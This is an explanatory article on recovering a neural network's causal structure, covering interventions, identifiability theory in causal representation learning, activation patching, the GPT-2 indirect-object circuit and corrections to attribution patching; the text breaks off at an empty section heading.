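# Recovering a neural network's causal structure from interventions and structural constraints

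## What is there to recover when every weight is already known?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps, which depend on a large set of numbers called weights. People design the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody writes the resulting computation by hand. Anyone who has the weights can run the network, stop it halfway, and read or change any intermediate number, but may still have no idea how the network recognises a harmful request. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the network's causal structure, meaning which variables it computes between input and output and how each leads to the next, in terms simpler than the raw arithmetic.

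### The network as a causal model

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. A unit's activation is its value for a particular input. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the main components are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves and combines information across positions in a text, so the computation at one word can draw on other words. An MLP block transforms each position separately, through a wide row of neurons that each apply the same nonlinear function. Both add their outputs to a shared running total, the residual stream, which later components take as input (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

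Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network with two hidden layers as

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

where X is the input, H1 and H2 are lists of activations, and Y is the output. These three equations already form a structural causal model, the framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect. Such a model consists of variables and, for each variable inside the system, an equation that computes it from its direct causes. X comes from outside.

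An *intervention* replaces all or part of one equation and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a researcher can set the third neuron of H2 to zero by replacing that neuron's equation with the constant 0, then compute Y through f3 as before. Pearl's notation for fixing all of H2 at a value h is do(H2 := h), and the output is then f3(h) for any X. The network is deterministic, so the same input under the same intervention always yields the same activations and the same Y.

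In most sciences, researchers hope to end up with a model like this. An epidemiologist, for example, has to infer the causal graph from data. For a neural network, the weights already specify the graph, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) accept in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network are known from the start. Experiments on single neurons do not add to these facts. As *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out, intervening on one neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, but the architecture already shows those links.

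### Why the known graph is not the explanation

Geiger and colleagues compare a large network to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact and people understand them through fewer, larger ones. They want an explanation at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between the physical details and the inputs and outputs. The low-level graph does not supply this explanation, and the first problem is with its units.

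A neuron is a unit of the architecture, but not necessarily of the computation. In some parts of a network, the coordinates are arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by the inverse of M, the two changes cancel. The network computes the same function with different numbers in its coordinates, so no single coordinate is special. In an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This does make individual neurons special, and it makes training more likely to align meaningful variables with them, but doesn't guarantee it.

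Researchers therefore look for *features*, variables that the network represents, often as directions in activation space. If a direction v represents "this text is in French", the strength of that feature is roughly the projection of an input's activations onto v. This direction may involve hundreds of neurons.

Conversely, many features can share a neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n.

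Elhage and colleagues illustrate the idea with five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along a neighbouring direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though that neighbour's feature is absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero removes this false signal and leaves the true feature at 0.69. But if two features are present, one on either side of a third, the absent one in the middle reads 0.62 and the two real ones read 0.19 each. The same filter then keeps the absent feature and removes both real ones. The scheme is useful only when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active on any one input, because such collisions are then rare.

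Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since five feature directions cannot each line up with one of two neuron axes, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Whatever the cause, the neuron seems to be an unreliable unit of analysis. Larger components are not obviously more reliable. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads also mix functions, and that some representations may spread over several layers.

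Even if the right units were known, most of the graph would be irrelevant to any one behaviour. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that a researcher proposes as the source of this behaviour, perhaps a handful of attention heads. A *mechanism* is the set of internal variables and the causal steps between them, such as finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. The field uses the word loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses of "mechanistic", including a purely cultural one, and only the narrowest requires a claim about causes.

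The full graph of a network does not determine how coarse the causal variables should be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes the extreme case of a causal model with a single hidden variable, which computes the entire function from input to output in one step and fits any network. Both this model and the full graph are correct, but the first explains nothing and the second is too large to follow. There are many intermediate graphs because, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes, researchers can group components into causal nodes in many ways. We still have to recover which of these groupings matches how the network gets its answer.

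### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorted causal questions into three rungs of a ladder, each requiring stronger evidence than the one below. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this ladder to a language model that refuses some requests. Here, h is the model's representation at one layer and y is whether the model refuses.

The lowest rung is association, which here means that h predicts refusal, so that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal, since an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both h and the decision. Mueller and colleagues give an example where this would matter. A model might refuse because it represents a request as toxic, or because the request mentions a particular demographic group, and the two may be correlated in the data a researcher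 has but not in later data.

On the intervention rung, the researcher sets h to a chosen value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. A difference shows that changing this layer alters refusal under the test conditions, but not that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist under a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

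A counterfactual question is about one case that has already happened. For example, if the model complied with a particular harmful prompt, what change to h would have made it refuse that prompt? The answer holds for that run, but extending it to other prompts requires a structural model of how the variables work.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for raw activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with any activation overwritten and observe the result. Counterfactual claims about concepts are still hard to verify, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful. To test this, researchers must already know which change to the activations amounts to "represented as harmful" and nothing else, which is the correspondence they set out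 to find.

### Where a mechanism lies and what it computes

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides an explanation into what the algorithm is and where in the network it sits. Evidence for one may not settle the other, as a tiny network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy the input, so A = X and B = X. The output is Y = A or B, which is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1. The whole network therefore computes Y = X.

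Suppose a researcher does not know the last step and sets both A and B to 0. The output falls to 0 for every input, so the behaviour runs through A and B. But this would happen whether the last step were "A or B" or "A and B". Ordinary inputs do not distinguish the two either, because A and B always agree. The researcher can tell them apart by setting only A to 0 while X is 1. B is still 1, so "A or B" gives 1 and "A and B" gives 0.

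Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then deriving which downstream quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same. They also separate information that a network represents from information that it uses. If the toy network had a third node C = X with no connection to Y, anyone could read the correct answer off C, but the network would not use C to compute Y.

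Some researchers look for a circuit and then interpret its parts, often with activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search for activations that could represent its variables. Neither approach guarantees a unique result, because a circuit may have several interpretations and an algorithm may match several parts of the network.

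### Identifiability and its two sources

*Identifiability* is the property that the evidence and the assumptions together leave only one answer, or one class of answers that everyone agrees to treat as the same. An *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives these ideas a precise form. A researcher chooses a set E of admissible explanations, a distribution μ over causal questions (such as "what is the output if A is set to 1?"), and a measure D of how far apart two answers are. Each explanation e then has an expected error

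L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

and the task is identifiable if exactly one e in E has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared harmless in advance.

In the toy network, the candidate circuits are the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, with every node outside the circuit set to 0. Suppose we only want to know what the network outputs on ordinary inputs. Three of the four candidates reproduce those outputs exactly, and they form the equivalence class. Reporting {A} as the circuit would be an arbitrary choice from that class.

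A *structural constraint*, a condition that the whole explanation must meet, can shrink the class. Requiring the smallest possible circuit removes {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}. These two circuits are symmetric, so no preference that treats the two nodes alike can distinguish them.

The other way is to intervene. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1. This rules out the circuit {B}, which omits A and predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out {A}. Only {A, B} is left, which the constraint had excluded, so a constraint can shorten the list of answers while removing the right one.

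Constraints are not always the weaker source. An activation vector (1, 1), for example, could be the sum of two features, one along each axis, or a single feature along the diagonal. Both accounts reproduce the vector exactly, but a preference for sparsity selects the single feature. Sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions, depend on such a preference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the admissible explanations when many models fit the same observations, and asking richer interventional questions when a network has several pathways that would each suffice alone.

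If some candidate predicts the result of every intervention exactly, further interventions can only narrow the set of candidates that do. But interventions can only distinguish among candidates already on the list, and someone has to know which interventions to try. Although the choice was obvious in the toy network, a backup pathway in a large network may matter only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which intervention will expose it.

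Interventional methods also rely on assumptions. A separate paper also titled *Position* (2026), on disclosing such assumptions, lists them for each method. One assumption of activation patching is that the copied activation does not switch on a parallel circuit that would otherwise stay dormant. If it does, the output can change as the researcher predicted, but through a route the network does not normally use.

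## What can constraints and interventions each settle in causal theory?

Causal theory studies this question in two settings. In the first, researchers can measure every variable and lack only the graph that connects them. In the second, they can measure only mixtures of the variables they care about. The second setting is closer to a neural network, because researchers can observe its neurons but not its features.

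### Known variables, unknown graph

Suppose we record three variables, X, Y and Z, without disturbing them. All three are correlated, but X and Z become independent once we compare only cases with the same value of Y. Three different graphs imply this pattern:

X → Y → Z
X ← Y ← Z
X ← Y → Z

In the first, X affects Z through Y. The second reverses both arrows, and in the third Y is a common cause. Any distribution that one of these graphs can produce, the other two can produce as well, because all three allow exactly the distributions of the form

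p(x, y, z) = p(x, y) · p(y, z) / p(y)

More data of the same kind therefore cannot distinguish them. Graphs that imply the same independencies are *Markov equivalent*, and these three form an equivalence class. Observation does rule out X → Y ← Z, in which X and Z are independent but become dependent when we condition on Y.

One intervention on Y distinguishes the three remaining graphs. If we set Y at random, only Z responds under X → Y → Z, only X responds under X ← Y ← Z, and both respond under X ← Y → Z.

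Even the observational step relied on a structural constraint. If we add an arrow from X to Z to the first graph, the new graph can produce any distribution over the three variables. It produces ours when the added arrow has no effect. Researchers usually exclude such graphs by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that the data contain no independencies beyond those the graph implies. But neither faithfulness nor a preference for fewer arrows distinguishes between the three graphs above, which have two arrows each.

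Stronger constraints can sometimes replace the intervention. If X is Gaussian (its values follow a bell curve) and Y is a linear function of X plus Gaussian noise, a model in which Y causes X fits equally well. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that non-Gaussian variables remove this ambiguity. The noise is then independent of the supposed cause only if the model has the correct causal direction. That direction can therefore be inferred from data collected without intervening, provided that the relation is linear.

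### Unknown variables

The problem gets harder when the variables themselves are hidden. Researchers then observe only measurements X = g(Z), where Z are the hidden, or *latent*, variables and g is an unknown *mixing function* that combines them. *Causal representation learning* is the study of when researchers can recover Z, g and the graph over Z from X.

In the simplest version, g is linear and there are no arrows among the latent variables. If two independent latent variables are Gaussian with equal variance, their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the data cannot distinguish one pair of axes from another. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that non-Gaussian variables solve this problem too, and independent component analysis (ICA) is the method that exploits them. For instance, two independent uniform variables fill a square whose sides show the directions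 of the axes.

This success depends on the mixing function g being linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if g can take any form, there are always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains that for any two random variables x1 and x2, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x1.

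A person's weight can be expressed as a percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of height, and height and percentile together determine weight. Height and this percentile therefore qualify as the two independent factors behind the data, but so do weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight. If the factors only have to be independent and determine the data, any measured variable can count as one of them.

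Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, cite this result and a 2019 one by Locatello and colleagues, and stress that recovery fails even in the easy case where no latent variable affects another. When latent variables do affect one another, there is a further ambiguity. Each variable in a causal model depends on its causes and its own noise, so the noises together determine every variable. A model whose latent variables are just these independent noises, with no arrows between them, therefore fits the observations as well as the true model.

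### One intervention per latent variable

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, proved that interventions can resolve this ambiguity when everything is linear. They assume that

- each latent variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus independent noise, and the graph has no cycles;
- the measurements are a linear function of the latent variables, the same in every experiment, and lose no information about them;
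- each experiment changes one latent variable, and the intervention is *perfect*, meaning that it cuts the variable off from all its causes.

Under these assumptions, observational data plus one intervention on each of the d latent variables determine the graph, the mixing and each intervention's target, up to relabeling of the latent variables. This holds even if the targets are unknown in advance, and for graphs with any number of arrows.

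The proof compares the inverse covariance matrix of the measurements before and after each intervention. The difference has rank 1 if the intervention's target has no causes and rank 2 otherwise. The algorithm can therefore find the variables with no causes, remove their contribution, and repeat the test on the remaining variables.

In the worst case, fewer than d interventions are not enough. Squires and colleagues give a two-variable example, which in equations is

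Z2 = ε2, Z1 = −Z2 + ε1
X1 = −2·Z1 + 2·Z2, X2 = 2·Z1 − Z2

where ε1 and ε2 are independent noises. Substituting the first line into the second gives

X1 = −2·ε1 + 4·ε2, X2 = 2·ε1 − 3·ε2

These last equations also describe a model in which the latent variables are ε1 and ε2 and neither affects the other. An intervention that changes the variance of Z2 changes only the variance of ε2, so the two models still agree. A perfect intervention on Z1 distinguishes them because it cuts the arrow from Z2 to Z1. The coefficients of ε2 in the measurements then change from 4 and −3 to 2 and −1, and the model without arrows cannot reproduce that change.

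Perfect interventions matter here because less can be recovered from *soft* interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence. With one soft intervention per variable, Squires and colleagues recover which variables are upstream of which, but not which arrows are direct.

### Fewer constraints, more interventions

The most general guarantees without linearity need more interventions, though relaxing linearity does not always raise the number. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that two different perfect interventions on each latent variable suffice when the mixing and the causal relations are smooth and the mixing is invertible. Researchers must know how many latent variables there are and which two datasets share a target, but not what the target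 is. The two interventions must also give the variable clearly different distributions, and the data must be faithful to the graph.

Varıcı and colleagues show that researchers need neither the pairing nor faithfulness if undisturbed data are also available. They also list several results that relax linearity only in part, for which one intervention per variable is still enough. One of these, by Buchholz and colleagues in 2023, allows nonlinear mixing but requires the latent relations to be linear and Gaussian. Another allows nonlinear latent relations as long as the mixing is linear.

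| Mixing | Relations among latent variables | Interventions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | None, and the variables are non-Gaussian | None (linear ICA) |
| Linear | Linear | One per variable (Squires and colleagues) |
| Any smooth, invertible function | Linear, Gaussian | One per variable (Buchholz and colleagues) |
| Any smooth, invertible function | Any smooth form | Two per variable (von Kügelgen and colleagues; Varıcı and colleagues) |

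From the first row to the second, dropping the assumption that the latent variables are unrelated raises the number of interventions required from zero to d in the worst case. The last row is weaker evidence of how many are required, because it gives a sufficient number that may not be the smallest. With only two latent variables, the result from von Kügelgen and colleagues requires one intervention on each, plus data collected without interventions and a condition that rules out finely tuned coincidences.

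Researchers can also reduce the requirements by trying to recover less. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) aims to recover only the latent graph, not the values of the hidden variables. It needs at most one intervention per hidden variable and does not assume linearity or faithfulness, but its guarantee covers only some graphs.

Intervening on many variables at once can also reduce the number of experiments. One design gives each latent variable a different binary number and runs two experiments for each digit, one targeting every variable with a 1 in that place and the other targeting every variable with a 0. Any two variables differ in some digit, so each is targeted in an experiment where the other is not. For 1,000 variables, this takes 20 experiments. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove that for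 d latent variables in the linear setting, a number of experiments proportional to log d is enough, even when the targets are unknown. Their result also requires data without interventions and a change in noise levels that affects each latent variable in a different proportion.

This saving depends on the kind of intervention. Lee and colleagues hold each target at a constant value. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) shows by counterexample that if interventions instead give the targets fresh random values, the same set of experiments may not reveal even which variables are upstream of which without data from the undisturbed system.

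All of these theorems need constraints. Even the most general ones assume that the mixing is invertible and stays the same across experiments, and that interventions act on chosen latent variables and leave the other mechanisms unchanged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that no interventional data can determine the labels of the latent variables or the scale on which they are measured.

### Sparsity as the constraint

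Another approach constrains the graph but not the functions. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) study latent variables that change over time and respond to recorded actions, which can be interventions with unknown targets. Their constraint, *mechanism sparsity*, is that each action affects few latent variables, or that each variable depends on few others from the previous moment. Among the models that fit the data perfectly, the researcher picks one with the fewest arrows.

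The running example is a video of a tree, a robot and a ball, with a remote control that affects only the robot's position. The pixels mix the three positions in a complicated way, but under the theorem's conditions, the control is enough to isolate the robot's position. The other learned variables may still be blends of all three positions. Two variables can be fully separated when each is affected by some action that doesn't affect the other. Three actions that each affect a different pair out of three variables would therefore separate all three, even though no action affects only one.

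Even without any actions, sparse dependence over time can make the underlying variables recoverable. Suppose each object's position depends on its own past, the tree can block the robot and the ball, and the robot can push the ball. Lachapelle and colleagues show that all three positions are then recoverable. If the robot also follows the ball, the two affect each other, and their positions remain entangled in the learned variables.

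The theorems also assume that latent variables do not affect each other within a single time step, and that the actions or the past have strong and varied enough effects, which Lachapelle and colleagues call sufficient influence. Without sufficient influence, the sparsest graph can be the wrong one. Suppose z1 and z2 each equal half their own previous value plus 0.3 times the other's previous value, with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, and an action directly affects only z1. This graph has four arrows from previous to current values and one from the action.

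Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables, (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2. The first keeps 0.8 of its previous value, the second keeps 0.2, and neither affects the other, but the action now affects both. This model fits the data equally well with four arrows instead of five, so choosing the model with the fewest arrows would favor it, even though the action really moves only z1. Lachapelle and colleagues give the general form of this example. Their theorem about dependence over time requires more variation than such a system has, because the past has the same linear effect at every moment.

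### Two features in two neurons

The same rotation shows what each kind of evidence contributes inside a network. Suppose a layer holds two features, z1 and z2, in two neurons:

h1 = (z1 − z2)/√2, h2 = (z1 + z2)/√2

and the network's output is y = z1 + z2 = √2·h2.

A researcher who does not know about the features can still intervene on the neurons. Setting h1 to any value leaves y unchanged, and setting h2 to c gives y = √2·c, so only h2 affects y, and further experiments on the neurons will add nothing. The researcher might reasonably report that the layer computes a single variable, h2. This account predicts every intervention correctly, but it omits that h2 combines two features. Many other accounts would predict the interventions equally well, since we can write y exactly in terms of any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane.

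Neuron interventions also disturb both features at once. With z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, both neurons are at about 0.71. Setting h1 to zero leaves an activation that corresponds to z1 = 0.5 and z2 = 0.5. The ablation looks harmless because the output is still 1, but if the two features never occur together, the network never enters this state without the intervention.

If only one feature is active at a time, inputs with z1 active lie along the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the plane of the two neurons, and inputs with z2 active lie along (−1, 1)/√2. A scatter plot of these activations shows two crossed lines. A preference for sparsity selects these directions as axes because each activation then has one nonzero coordinate, rather than the two it has in the neuron basis. Sparse autoencoders are trained to find the same regularity in much larger spaces.

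This step needs no interventions, but it doesn't use the output, so the scatter plot would look the same if the output were z1 alone or z1 − z2. To find out how the output depends on each feature, the researcher can move the activation by one unit along each direction in turn. Here y rises by 1 both times, so the output uses both features equally. In a network this simple, the researcher could also calculate this from the weights. In a deep nonlinear network, the effect usually depends on the input and on all the later layers, so running the experiment is easier.

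Both steps can fail together. If z1 and z2 are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, the scatter plot is a round cloud with the same spread in every direction, so it doesn't reveal their axes. Interventions on the neurons still show that only h2 matters, and neither kind of evidence identifies z1 and z2.

### What carries over to trained networks

The architecture fixes every arrow between a network's neurons, so Markov equivalence is not a problem there. The problem of unknown variables still applies. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues consider models trained to compress activations into latent coordinates and reconstruct them. As with word embeddings, the next step can undo any invertible change of coordinates, so the reconstruction error does not favour one set of coordinates over another. One solution may have separate coordinates for speech and music, while another with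 the same error mixes speech and music in both coordinates. The ambiguity from nonlinear mixing also returns when researchers match a network to an algorithm through an alignment map that may take any form.

The theorems themselves are harder to transfer to neural networks. Most assume that each latent variable has its own independent noise, whereas a network's units are deterministic and all randomness comes from the choice of input. Deterministic copies also violate faithfulness. In the toy network with A = X, B = X and Y = A OR B, Y is independent of B given A, although B is a direct cause of Y.

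Superposition, where a layer holds more features than it has neurons, is a more serious obstacle. Every guarantee above for recovering latent variables requires at least as many measurements as variables, because otherwise the mixing has no inverse. Superposition violates that condition, so sparsity has to make up for the missing dimensions as well as determine the axes.

In other respects, networks are much easier to study than the systems the theorems were written for. Researchers can generate as much data as their computing resources allow. This matters because identifiability theorems assume a perfect fit to unlimited data, and real estimates can converge slowly. When Squires and colleagues tested their method on a model fitted to gene-expression data, they used between one million and 100 million simulated samples. Researchers can also run the same input with and without a change and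 compare the results. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat such matched pairs as stronger evidence than separate datasets, but usually hard to obtain.

The theorems assume experiments that change chosen latent variables and leave the mechanisms of the others intact. Setting a neuron's value does not do this. In the rotated example, setting h2 to zero forces z1 and z2 to be equal and opposite, which creates a new dependence between them. To intervene on z1 alone, a researcher must already know its direction, which the theorems were supposed to provide. The result that one intervention per variable is enough therefore does not extend to ablating each neuron once.

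One way around this is to change the input, which in turn changes the network's features. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that change, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it cannot separate them.

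How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the purpose. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recovering each variable from recovering blocks of variables that may stay mixed within each block. Joshi and colleagues suggest that recovering a block may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, but that editing a single piece of its knowledge requires recovering the individual variables.

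## How do interventions on internal states locate a mechanism, and how do they mislead?

Researchers can overwrite the output of an attention head without knowing which features that output encodes. When looking for a mechanism in a language model, they therefore usually start with whole components, such as heads and MLP blocks, and test which of them a behaviour depends on.

### Activation patching

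The standard experiment is activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as three runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know which components help a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output, which should favour "Rome".
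3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The usual measure is the logit difference, LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before converting scores to probabilities. The recovery score is

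recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the recovery score is 2/8, or 0.25. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean behaviour. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest and compares the scores.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to probabilities because components' contributions to the logits roughly add up. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

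The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching can find. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that handle the person. It misses any component that computes that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

*Denoising* copies clean activations into a corrupted run. The reverse, *noising*, copies corrupted activations into a clean run to show which corruptions break the behaviour.

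### Ways to remove a component

An ablation removes a component's contribution, but later layers still need a value in its place. *Zero ablation* supplies zeros, which is simple, but zero has no special meaning for most components, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant. *Mean ablation* substitutes the component's average over a set of inputs, which keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies. *Resampling ablation* takes the value from a run on a different input, so this is the same as noising.

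The way a prompt is corrupted can change how important a component appears. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting factual prompts in GPT-2 XL: swapping the subject for a similar one, and adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. The peak importance of MLP blocks in the early-middle layers appeared two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into abnormal states, which would make swapping subjects the better guide to how it normally works.

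### A circuit for indirect objects

The best-known application of these methods is a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The answer is the indirect object, "Mary", so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). The model prefers the right name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

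Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation instead. They averaged activations over sentences with the same templates but three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the shop, Lucy gave a drink to". These averages keep information about the grammar but not about which name repeats.

*Path patching* is used to find connections between heads. Ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything downstream, so it cannot show whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head. Path patching replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the output, and keeps the original value along the others.

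They worked backwards from the output. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) had the largest direct positive effect. These Name Mover Heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Four S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce their attention to the repeated name. The S-Inhibition Heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Some of these attend from the second "John" to the first, while others attend to the word after the first "John", using information that another group of heads wrote there.

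The full circuit has 26 heads. Two of them, the Negative Name Mover Heads, make the correct answer less likely, perhaps because this limits the penalty when the model is wrong. When all heads outside the circuit are ablated and the MLP blocks are left intact, the circuit keeps 87% of the original logit difference.

The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the result is still better evidence for the proposed algorithm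 than another ablation on the same sentences would be.

### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues relied heavily on manual inspection. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) summarises two automated alternatives. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) uses intervention tests to search the graph of components and connections. Edge attribution patching ranks the connections by their estimated effects, which avoids testing each one.

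Exact patching of N components takes N separate interventions per prompt, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes. *Attribution patching* takes much less computation because it estimates all N effects from one backward pass. A backward pass computes the gradient, which is how fast the output would change with a small change in each activation.

Let M(a) be the output score as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that a patch would make. The exact effect and the estimate are

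exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)
attribution patching = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate assumes that M is linear between a and a + δ. If M(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 3, the exact effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 · 2 = 4. The *integrated gradients* variant averages the gradient at several points along this interval. Here the average is 4, which gives the correct effect of 4 · 2 = 8, but each extra point requires another backward pass.

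Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes its curvature. In the example, H is 2, so the correction is ½ · 2 · 2 · 2 = 4 and the total is again 8. For a real component, one additional backward pass gives the correction without computing all of H.

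Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinearity in the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the component therefore cannot work well.

For the five most important heads in GPT-2 on the IOI task, attribution patching had an average error of 18.1% of the range of true effects. The correction reduced this to 12.0%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each reduced it to 3.0%. Integrated gradients had an error of 3.3% with the same number of backward passes. Such errors can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head 4.11, which helps detect repeated names, ranked 7th by exact patching, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after the correction.

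The correction can also increase the error. On the same task in Pythia-410M, another small language model, the single-step version raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5% because the patch was too large for the approximation. Using five steps reduced it to 18.0%, slightly worse than the 17.3% for integrated gradients. The correction's advantage is clearest in larger models. Zhang and Wang estimate that applying integrated gradients to each head of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 25 GPU-days per task. The five-step correction reduced the IOI error in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 3.5%.

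Exact patches on a few components may fix much of the remaining error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2.

All these approximations estimate the result of actually patching one component, so even a perfect approximation would have the same limits as that experiment.

### What a positive result shows

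Heimersheim and Nanda interpret denoising as a test of whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it. Both results depend on the prompts and on the state of the rest of the network.

A made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the difference between denoising and noising. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt is two random words. In denoising, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already reflects the head's work. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. In noising, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. A researcher who used only denoising could therefore report the neuron and miss the head.

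Neither test shows that a circuit is unique, since other sets of components might also restore the behaviour. A component that fails the necessity test may still help produce the behaviour.

### Two units that do the same job

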